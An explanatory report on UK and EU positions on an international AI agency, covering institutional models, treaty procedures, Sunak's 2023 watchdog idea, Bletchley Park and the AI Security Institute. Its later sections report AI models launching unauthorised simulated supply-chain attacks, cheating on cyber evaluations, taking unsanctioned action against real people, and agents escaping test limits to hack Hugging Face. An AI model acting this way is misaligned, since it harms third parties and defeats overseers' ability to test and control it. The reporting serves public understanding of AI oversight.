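# United Kingdom and European Union positions on an international AI agency

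## What would an international AI agency do, and who decides for the UK and the EU?

An international AI agency would be a permanent body that states set up and give some power to write standards for artificial intelligence, check compliance, or both. No such body exists. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed many versions, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposals are most often based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. British prime ministers and European Union leaders have taken up the idea in some form, and both have changed their positions.

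Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed out that national rules alone may fail to protect even the country that writes them, because AI products, and the harm from accidents or misuse, cross borders. Governments that fear falling behind also have a reason to regulate lightly. Rather than propose one agency to do everything, the authors, who worked at universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, sorted eight functions into four possible institutions: a commission of experts, an organisation for standards and monitoring, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven categories.

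### Six functions

For following British and European policy, six functions matter most. They call for different staff and for very different degrees of consent from states.

The mildest role for an international AI agency is to assess the science. Experts gather evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, and governments draw their own conclusions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for the climate without regulating anything, and a similar panel for AI would not regulate either. Ho and colleagues thought this was a worthwhile aim in most circumstances, but they doubted that a broad intergovernmental panel could reach agreement, because there was little research on the risks and politics could interfere with the experts' work. Maas and Villalobos add that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, whereas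 climate scientists have rich data.

Setting standards means agreeing on what developers must do, such as which dangerous abilities they must test for before releasing a model. Large groups of states tend to reach such agreements slowly. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may already be outdated and widely available, as Ho and colleagues observed, so a standard can be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

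Testing or inspection lets someone other than the developer or its government verify that an agreed rule is being kept. Ho and colleagues described several levels of intrusiveness. At the lowest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. At higher levels, an international body reviews whether each country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it applies them. At the highest, inspectors visit large data centres. Each level is harder to agree on than the one below it. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is about as intrusive as any proposal so far. States would accept continuous on-site checks on their declared clusters of AI chips, and would have to switch off hardware whenever the available methods could not give enough assurance about its use.

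Sharing incident reports requires less of states. A government or company that discovers a serious failure tells the others so they can look for the same fault. The precedent is a 1986 convention under which states give early notice of nuclear accidents. One of the proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected is for AI alerts modelled on Interpol's "red notices".

An agency could also convene states when AI reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers agreed duties or meetings. For example, states might agree in advance to meet once tests show that a model can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. This would require working standards and tests, someone to run the tests, and governments that accept the results. The closest existing equivalent is probably the World Health Organization's power to declare an international public health emergency.

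Enforcing means penalising those who break the rules, which can involve withdrawing technical help, suspending membership, or imposing trade barriers or sanctions. Maas and Villalobos summarise a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI. Members would then restrict trade with countries that lacked a certificate or whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries.

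Proposals usually combine several of these. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The September 2026 Call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for an international institution that combines standards, verification and convening. Someone who favours "an IAEA for AI" may therefore want anything from shared test methods to a right to enter data centres.

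The table compares five existing bodies that advocates often cite. ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches for weaknesses in the world's financial system.

| Function | IAEA | ICAO | IPCC | CERN | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | In part | No | Yes | No | Yes, for financial risk |
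| Set standards | Yes | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Test or inspect | Yes, nuclear sites | Yes, governments' oversight | No | No | Peer review |
| Share incident reports | Yes | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Convene states at a capability threshold | No | No | No | No | No |
| Enforce | Weakly | No | No | No | No |

### Where the existing bodies get their authority

The IAEA draws its authority from a treaty, its Statute, and from further agreements in which states accept inspection. The Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. This right applies only to projects the agency supports and to activities for which states have asked for safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the tools: accounts of declared material, site visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

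When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board can stop the agency's assistance, call for the return of materials and report the country to the UN Security Council. Diplomatic pressure and sanctions may follow, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025), but any of the five permanent members can veto them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report that breach to the Security Council until 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the resolution. Russia and China, which both hold vetoes in the Council, opposed it.

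The agency also took decades to acquire its present powers. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, became central to non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and gained wider rights of access only through the Additional Protocol of 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who doubt that AI allows so much time. The agency's founding is also relevant to the British and European debate because, on paper, Britain, France and Canada could have started it with smaller countries and neither superpower. Its Statute could take effect once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

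How far the nuclear model carries over to AI depends mostly on what inspectors could measure. They can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to measure, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Supporters of verification answer that advanced AI still needs large buildings housing large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Monitoring chips could reveal a large training run, but would not by itself show what the finished model can do, which is what a capability threshold depends on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that most analyses stress such differences, and several authors would rather combine parts of the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO.

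ICAO gets its authority from the 1944 Chicago Convention. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its member states agree technical standards and then write them into their own rules. A state that cannot comply must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO audits governments rather than airlines or airports. Mandatory audits began in January 1999 after widespread concern about the quality of national oversight, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 of its 193 member states. Anyone can look up a country's marks in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

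Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains that ICAO cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route. Other states can apply pressure by refusing flights from a country whose oversight falls short. An AI agency on this pattern would never need to inspect a company's model. It would assess whether the American, British or Chinese government could supervise the companies on its territory. This would protect trade secrets but rely heavily on the honesty and skill of national regulators.

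Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its authority comes from its member governments, which commission and approve its reports. Under a convention that took effect in 1954, CERN's member states pay for shared laboratories and govern them through a council. CERN performs none of the six functions. A "CERN for AI" would build or study AI systems and might produce good safety research, but it would have no authority over anyone else's models.

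The Financial Stability Board has no founding treaty. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created it in 2009 after the financial crisis, and its authority comes from their political backing. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to exchange information, assess weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate the bodies that write financial standards and review one another's performance. Its decisions do not legally bind its members. Governments can set up a board like this in months, but a government that loses interest can ignore it.

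### Who can commit Britain

In Britain, ministers negotiate and sign treaties before Parliament has a formal role. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a signed treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can vote against ratification repeatedly, which in principle blocks the treaty for as long as a majority opposes it. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers may still ratify the treaty after explaining why. The Act does not guarantee a debate, and neither House can amend the text.

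Parliament has more leverage over domestic law. A treaty does not change British law by itself, so a government would need legislation to give foreign inspectors a right to enter a data centre or to make a company hand over a model for testing.

A prime minister can sign a political declaration, such as a summit statement or a joint call, without a vote in Parliament, and a successor can drop it just as easily. Nearly everything Britain has said about an international AI body since 2023 has been in declarations of this kind, so a new prime minister can quickly change the British position.

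### Who can commit the EU

The EU is harder to read, because several people and institutions speak for it with different degrees of authority.

The president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can endorse an idea in a speech or sign a public call. Doing so shows where the Commission stands and may foreshadow a formal proposal, but it does not bind the EU or its 27 member states. The Commission may need approval from the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, even to sign a non-binding agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it.

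The EU negotiates and concludes treaties under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission recommends opening negotiations, or the EU's foreign policy chief does if the treaty mainly concerns foreign and security policy. The Council then decides whether to grant a negotiating mandate, which authorises the talks, names the negotiator and may include instructions. Once a text exists, the Council decides whether to sign the treaty and later whether to conclude it, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification. The Council normally acts by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, though some subjects require unanimity. Before conclusion, the European Parliament must consent to any agreement that creates a specific institutional framework, has important budgetary implications or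 covers fields in which Parliament legislates jointly with the Council. A treaty founding an AI agency would almost certainly need consent on at least one of these grounds, unless it dealt exclusively with foreign and security policy.

The EU has already used this procedure once for AI, when the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. (The Council of Europe is a separate 46-member organisation that includes Britain.) The Commission signed the convention for the EU on 5 September 2024, and Britain signed separately the same day. That convention created no inspectorate, however, and inspections would raise the question of whether the EU or its member states have the legal power to agree to them. The EU's AI Act gives the EU a strong claim to negotiate on commercial models, but it excludes military and national security uses,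 and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. An agency whose inspectors touched on those matters would probably need a "mixed" agreement, which every member state ratifies alongside the EU.

Member states also keep their own foreign policies. Leaders from eight of the 27 signed the September 2026 Call alongside the Commission president when it was published. The other 19 were free not to sign, and she did not sign on their behalf.

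The EU is an observer in the United Nations General Assembly. Resolution 65/276, adopted in May 2011, lets EU representatives speak early in debates, circulate documents, present proposals that the member states have agreed and reply to remarks about the EU. They cannot vote, co-sponsor resolutions or put forward candidates. The 27 member states vote individually, usually after agreeing a common position. The UK has its own vote in the Assembly and a permanent seat with a veto in the Security Council. France is the only EU member state that also has a permanent seat and a veto.

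An agency's membership rules would determine whether the EU could join. The IAEA's Statute admits only states, so an agency that copied it could admit France and Estonia but not the EU. But founders can write broader rules. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization changed its constitution in 1991 to admit the European Community, and the Commission is a member of the Financial Stability Board in its own right, alongside the Bank of England and the British Treasury.

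### Prime ministers and main turns

- October 2022: Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, becomes prime minister.
- June 2023: Sunak offers Britain as the home of global AI safety regulation.
- September 2023: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, calls for an IPCC-like panel on AI.
- November 2023: Sunak hosts an international summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test frontier AI.
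- July 2024: Keir Starmer, of the Labour Party, becomes prime minister.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
- November 2024: AISI and its counterparts abroad hold their first meeting as the International Network.
- February 2025: Britain and the United States decline to sign the Paris statement at the AI Action Summit, and AISI becomes the AI Security Institute.
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly creates a Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
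- 2026: Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, becomes prime minister.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch the September 2026 Call; von der Leyen signs it and Britain does not.
- 9 November 2026: some governments and companies sign the Paris Call, a separate text on AI safety, at a meeting held by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.
- November 2027: the G20 is due to meet in Manchester, where Britain hopes that it will adopt an agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact.

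## What did Rishi Sunak want to bring to London in 2023?

The Times reported on 3 June 2023 that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was considering a global AI watchdog in London. By the end of the year Britain had hosted an international summit and set up a national testing institute, but it had no watchdog. Sunak never published a plan for one, so the evidence of what he wanted comes from his speeches, a press conference, a parliamentary hearing and newspaper reports. The most specific details come from the newspapers' unnamed sources.

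### What officials told newspapers and what Sunak said

According to agency accounts of the Times story carried by NDTV and the Indian magazine The Week (2023), Downing Street was considering several ideas, including a global authority in London modelled on the IAEA. An unnamed minister said Britain would be "the best place" for any new body because many leading AI companies already had a strong presence there. An unnamed government source said only that Sunak saw a need for countries to align their approaches. The plans were at an early stage, though the government might recruit quickly if Sunak went ahead. The accounts did not describe the authority's membership, legal basis or powers.

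The point about recruitment is odd because an organisation like the IAEA starts with a treaty and hires its staff afterwards. Some officials may have imagined a body that Britain would set up alone and other countries would join later, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

Sunak travelled to Washington the following week. On 7 June the government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said that Sunak would push for an "international framework" with like-minded allies and companies. It also presented Brexit as an advantage that let Britain respond faster to a changing market. The release did not mention an agency or a regulator.

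Journalists covering the visit kept reporting the larger ambition. *UK to host world's first AI summit, PM Rishi Sunak says*, an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post, reported that Sunak was pitching for a future global regulator in London. Manila Bulletin's *UK PM in US to discuss tech, Ukraine with Biden* cited "sources" for the same wish, and Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK in His Meeting* reported that he hoped for a London watchdog.

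Sunak himself was vaguer in Washington. He told broadcasters on 8 June that Britain was "well placed" to take a leading role in a "global architecture for regulation", according to LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023). That phrase could mean a treaty organisation or just a set of rules that several countries agree to follow. President Joe Biden then said that the United States was looking to Britain to lead in the autumn by putting together "a proposal, a group of nations". Neither man mentioned an agency in LBC's account.

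Sunak's best-known line came four days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), when he said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". The line ended a short passage about the coming summit, which he compared with the annual UN climate conferences. He then moved on to public services without naming an institution. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*, written from extracts Downing Street released in advance, described him as positioning Britain as a potential home for a global regulator. That was a fair guess after a week of briefings, but it went further than the speech.

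Sunak said publicly that he wanted global regulation of AI to be based in Britain. The claim that he was considering an authority like the IAEA comes from unnamed officials. Several newspapers reported versions of it, so it was probably true, but the idea was only "under consideration" in Downing Street and far from being a government proposal.

### The ideas around him

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 2023, and he met Sunak shortly before the Times story appeared. *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a summary of a press article from that June, mentions both facts together. The timing makes Altman a plausible source of the idea, but it does not show that he suggested London or that Sunak took the model from him.

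Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor, thought the government should draw on both the IAEA and CERN. In Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, he called the models complementary because CERN offered a way to develop AI in a "very controlled environment" and the IAEA offered a way to regulate it. Javid wanted Western governments to back the research, but the IAEA's members include Russia and China, and Britain never settled whether its plan was for allies or for everyone. The same article quotes an unnamed ally of Sunak, who had told the Financial Times that the first task was to agree a joint approach. A summit could do that without a new organisation.

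The most developed version came from outside the government, in a report that the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published soon after the London Tech Week speech. It called for a national AI laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. According to The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*, Sentinel would research and test AI with companies and other countries, and within five years would "form the international regulatory function across the AI ecosystem". According to extracts in Times Higher Education, the laboratory would loosely resemble CERN and would aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator that worked like the IAEA.

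Blair and Hague thus offered a route to an agency that did not begin with a treaty. Britain would first build technical expertise that other governments lacked and would come to rely on. The plan was weakest at its last step, because expertise alone could not give a British laboratory authority over foreign companies. Other countries might gladly read its test results without granting it that authority.

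Money was another difficulty. The report cited Google DeepMind's budget, about £1 billion a year, as a guide to what a leading laboratory would need. Sunak's existing taskforce on advanced AI had £100 million for two financial years, about a twentieth as much per year. Blair and Hague also wanted Britain to push for a new UN framework with the United States and other allies, and to work with the EU on regulation that matched American standards.

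### From a watchdog to a summit

Sunak played down the idea of an agency on 4 July, a month after the Times story, while giving evidence to the Liaison Committee of House of Commons select committee chairs. Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, asked whether the summit was for like-minded countries or for all countries, as the IAEA is. Sunak answered hesitantly, calling it "quite early thinking" and speaking of bringing together people who saw the problem in a similar way. He said the world was "a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI" (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2023). The New Statesman (2023) concluded that nobody should now expect the summit to transform AI regulation.

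At the same hearing Sunak listed safeguards that governments might want, including watermarks on AI-generated material, disclosure before a company trains or releases a model, and licences for large training runs. Licensing would have been a substantial regulatory power, and an international agency could have checked that each country used it properly. But Sunak thought governments could do "lots of this without legislation", at least at first. On 20 July the junior minister Paul Scully answered a parliamentary question about what the government was doing on licences by pointing to its existing "proportionate" framework of principles, assurance techniques and technical standards (Scully 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

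By October, Britain wanted countries at the summit to sign a joint position on AI's potential for "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). A week after that report, on 26 October, Sunak announced in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that Britain would open an AI Safety Institute and that he would propose an international panel of experts modelled on the IPCC. His "ultimate goal" was for countries to work together to ensure that AI systems were safe before release, and Britain would contribute by making its institute's work available to the world.

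Like the first half of the Blair–Hague plan, Sunak's proposal was for Britain to build a laboratory and share its findings. He did not suggest the plan's second half, in which the laboratory would grow into a regulator.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped to organise the summit as the prime minister's representative. He told MPs on 8 November that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy if the main result had been to put AI safety on the international agenda. He had started work in the department responsible about ten weeks before giving this evidence. The transcript is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

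### What Bletchley Park produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. It made at least a small start on four of the six functions of an agency.

| Function | What the summit produced | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | An international report on the state of the science | No policy recommendations |
| Set standards | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI | No specific rules for developers |
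| Test or inspect | An agreement that governments could test new models before release | Voluntary, and limited to Western companies and a small group of governments |
| Share incident reports | Nothing | |
| Convene states at a capability threshold | Further summits in South Korea and France | Held by the calendar, whatever AI could do by then |
| Enforce | Nothing | |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks and stressed that both the United States and China had agreed to it. According to Clifford, even the meaning of "frontier AI" was contentious when negotiations began. The organisers kept the text fairly general to get agreement. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty, and placed no formal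 obligations on its signatories. GZERO Media (2023) likewise called it a statement of intent.

The discussions also exposed disagreements that an agency would have had to settle before writing rules. Clifford mentioned open-source models, which developers release in full for anyone to study and adapt. Supporters value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology. Opponents answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. Governments also disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety problems, and about what poorer countries should get from a technology that a handful of companies control.

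The testing agreement came closest to what an inspectorate does. Until then, companies had mostly tested their own models. Clifford thought companies did not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them, and that competition would push them to release models sooner. Under the agreement, nine developers would work with governments, including their security agencies, to test the next generation of models for extreme risks before release. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Britain added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. The governments were those of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, together with Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

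The companies made no legally binding commitment. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", Clifford told the committee. He believed that they had entered the agreement in good faith, and Britain was already negotiating detailed access terms with three of them. Still, the companies only had to stop cooperating to escape testing, whereas a state that wants to escape IAEA inspections has to break or leave a treaty. The new institute would do Britain's share of the testing.

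Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that binding rules were not among the summit's goals, so none of this was a failed attempt at regulation. The result was small by the standard of June's newspaper stories, but close to the most that Clifford said the organisers had hoped for.

### Why there was no agency

Sunak never explained why he dropped the idea of a London authority, perhaps because he had never announced it. Four explanations are plausible, and the dates help distinguish between them.

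One is that Washington would not support it. The United States wanted to keep its own leading role. On 30 October, two days before the summit at Bletchley Park, Biden signed an executive order that required companies developing advanced models to tell the federal government about their safety tests. At the summit on 1 November, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American safety institute, six days after Sunak had announced the British one. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London on American AI policy the same day. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quoted Raimondo as saying that "we will compete as nations", even though countries had to look for global solutions together. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that the Americans had "cut across the summit".

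Both governments denied any rivalry. British officials did not see Harris's speech as overshadowing the summit, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics*. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit.

Sunak had already called an AI version of the IAEA a distant prospect in July, so the announcement of the American institute in November cannot have ended the London plan. Washington could have warned him privately before July, but the accounts of the June visit do not report that he formally proposed an agency or that Biden refused one. They do show that Biden publicly supported a summit and a group of nations. The lack of American support for an agency probably mattered a great deal, because most of the companies it would have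 inspected were American, and only the United States could have given foreign inspectors legal powers over them on American soil. This is a good explanation of why the plan could not have worked, but it is less certain that it was why Sunak gave the plan up.

Critics also doubted that a middle-sized country outside the EU could host a global regulator. Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote on 7 June that it was far from clear whether other countries would "hand it the keys". The EU was about to finish its AI Act, and Japan had offered a lighter model since 2019. American and EU officials had discussed AI safeguards in Sweden that May without inviting Britain. *Rishi Sunak's gambit*, in the British press digest The Week, quoted The Economist's view that American dominance and a shortage of computing power could frustrate Sunak's ambition. Bloomberg noted in November that Britain's AI industry had attracted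 $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit a brief success but said that Britain's position was weaker outside the EU.

These were outsiders' opinions, and there is little sign that they changed the government's mind. Ministers argued instead that Brexit made Britain quicker. The objection also confuses hosting an international body with dominating its field. Austria hosts the IAEA without dominating nuclear technology. But a host needs the consent of the countries that do dominate the field, which for AI means the United States first and then China.

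In June and early July, Sunak was describing the summit as a meeting of like-minded countries. By October he had invited China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China signed the declaration and agreed to the science report, but did not join the testing agreement. Some reports suggested that it had refused, and Kinnard wrote that it had missed the second day. But Clifford told MPs that Chinese officials had attended a meeting of ministers that day, while Sunak chaired a separate session on testing for countries with "long-standing security co-operation". He said the organisers had planned this split from early on.

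Clifford reasoned that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western companies did not serve customers inside it, so the two groups of governments had different companies to test. He added that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, because Britain did not have broad security cooperation with it, although the standards on each side might converge. This is direct evidence that inspection conflicted with worldwide membership. Countries would let China discuss the risks with them, but not help test their companies' models for use in cyber or biological attacks. This conflict does not explain why Sunak abandoned the agency, since he had played it down before he publicly invited China.

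The evidence is strongest for Britain's own policy, and much of it is in Sunak's words. A government white paper in March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and competition. In his October speech, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The science committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of the legislative programme it announced in November. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared beside Clifford, said ministers had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. MPs on the committee were unconvinced. Greg Clark pointed out that the American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators, while Mian could not yet say whether the British one would.

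Sunak entertained the idea in June even though this policy was already in place. But the policy made him an awkward founder for an agency like the IAEA, which checks compliance with rules. His government was unwilling to write such rules for companies in Britain, so it would have been asking other states to accept duties that it had not imposed at home. At the close of the summit, he said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, according to Newswav, but that for the time being governments could move faster without laws.

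## How much of an agency's work can the UK's AI institute do?

AISI is the closest thing Britain has to the watchdog that newspapers described in June 2023. It tests frontier AI, employs specialists that most governments lack and has outlasted the two prime ministers before Andy Burnham. But it is a unit of the British government and has no legal power over any company.

### From taskforce to government unit

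The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months hiring people who could evaluate advanced models. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, he promised "a global hub on AI safety". Its staff would test new models before and after release, do basic safety research and exchange information with others. They would study risks from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

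"Global hub" described an ambition, not a legal status. The American institute and the government of Singapore agreed to work with AISI, and several other governments sent supportive statements, but none became a member. The German government said only that it was "interestedly taking notice".

The institute grew quickly. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had taken on 23 researchers since October and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests. Its budget is now about $80 million a year, going by an Associated Press (2026) report that its American counterpart receives about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* called AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in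 the world, but its budget is less than a tenth of the Google DeepMind budget that Blair and Hague cited in 2023.

No Act of Parliament created AISI. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records the move, and the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specifies that AISI joined a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This brought it closer to the prime minister but gave it no new powers. A later prime minister could move or shrink it just as easily.

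Ministers had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, this was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Such a law would have made the institute harder to abolish, but would not necessarily have let it demand anything from companies. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied by describing its research into cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

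### One evaluation, from access to publication

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows how the arrangement works in practice.

AISI relies on developers to give it access to their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers and had tested more than 30 models. OpenAI chose to give the institute access to Astra before releasing it publicly in September 2026.

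AISI tested a different version of the model from the one customers use. Developers usually add classifiers to a finished model, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that AISI ran its test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The test shows how the underlying model behaves if someone gets past the filters, but not how often an ordinary customer would see the same behaviour. An outsider with access only to the public product could not have run this test, which is why early and privileged access matters so much to the institute.

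AISI tested whether Astra would engage in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker harms people by tampering with software they rely on. In simulations, Astra engaged in such attacks without authorisation, and more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Such results depend on how testers set up the experiment. AISI found in 2026 that giving agents more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the frontier seemed to move. It also found that models cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Any agreement based on capability thresholds would therefore have to specify test conditions too. Otherwise, two governments could test the same model with different computing budgets and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

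AISI shares its results with the developer and the British government, and decides what to make public. It published the Astra findings on 28 September, after the model's release. The public often does not know which models the institute has. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. This discretion may help keep companies cooperative, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company does not give AISI access.

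If a test reveals a problem, AISI can recommend changes. Narayan said in March 2026 that its testers had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. Ministers can also warn those who might be harmed. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable at cyber offence. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers told businesses about the finding in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords, in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, that AISI's findings also go to existing regulators.

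AISI cannot order a developer to delay a release or withdraw a model, no matter how alarming a result is.

### AISI and the six functions

Of an international agency's six functions, AISI is best at assessing the science. It coordinated the international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of its own tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling was speeding up. A panel that only reviewed published research would struggle to keep up with this pace and would lack AISI's access to unreleased models.

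Testing is AISI's other strength, though it can test closed models only if their developers provide them. It has no right to enter a data centre, demand training records or license a model. AISI can test "open-weight" models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. AISI also found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

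Britain can learn a good deal about Chinese AI by studying open-weight models, even without an agreement with Beijing. This partly makes up for China's absence from the Bletchley testing agreement. But AISI can download a model only after its developer has published it, which is too late to influence the release.

AISI contributes to standards but cannot require companies or other governments to adopt them. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and has published principles for testing safeguards. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices that it thought frontier developers most urgently needed.

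AISI is in a weaker position on incident reports, although it has set an example by reporting an incident of its own. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in the incident and changed the security of its test environment. Any future inspectorate that handles dangerous models can also cause harm itself, so governments have good reason to ask how secure its laboratory is before they let it have such a model.

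The institute's publication of its own failure does not oblige anyone else to report theirs. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The clearest duty to report came from the United States, where President Donald Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

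AISI has no power to convene states or to enforce anything. It can issue warnings, such as the one Burnham relayed to MPs in November 2026, but no government has agreed to act on them.

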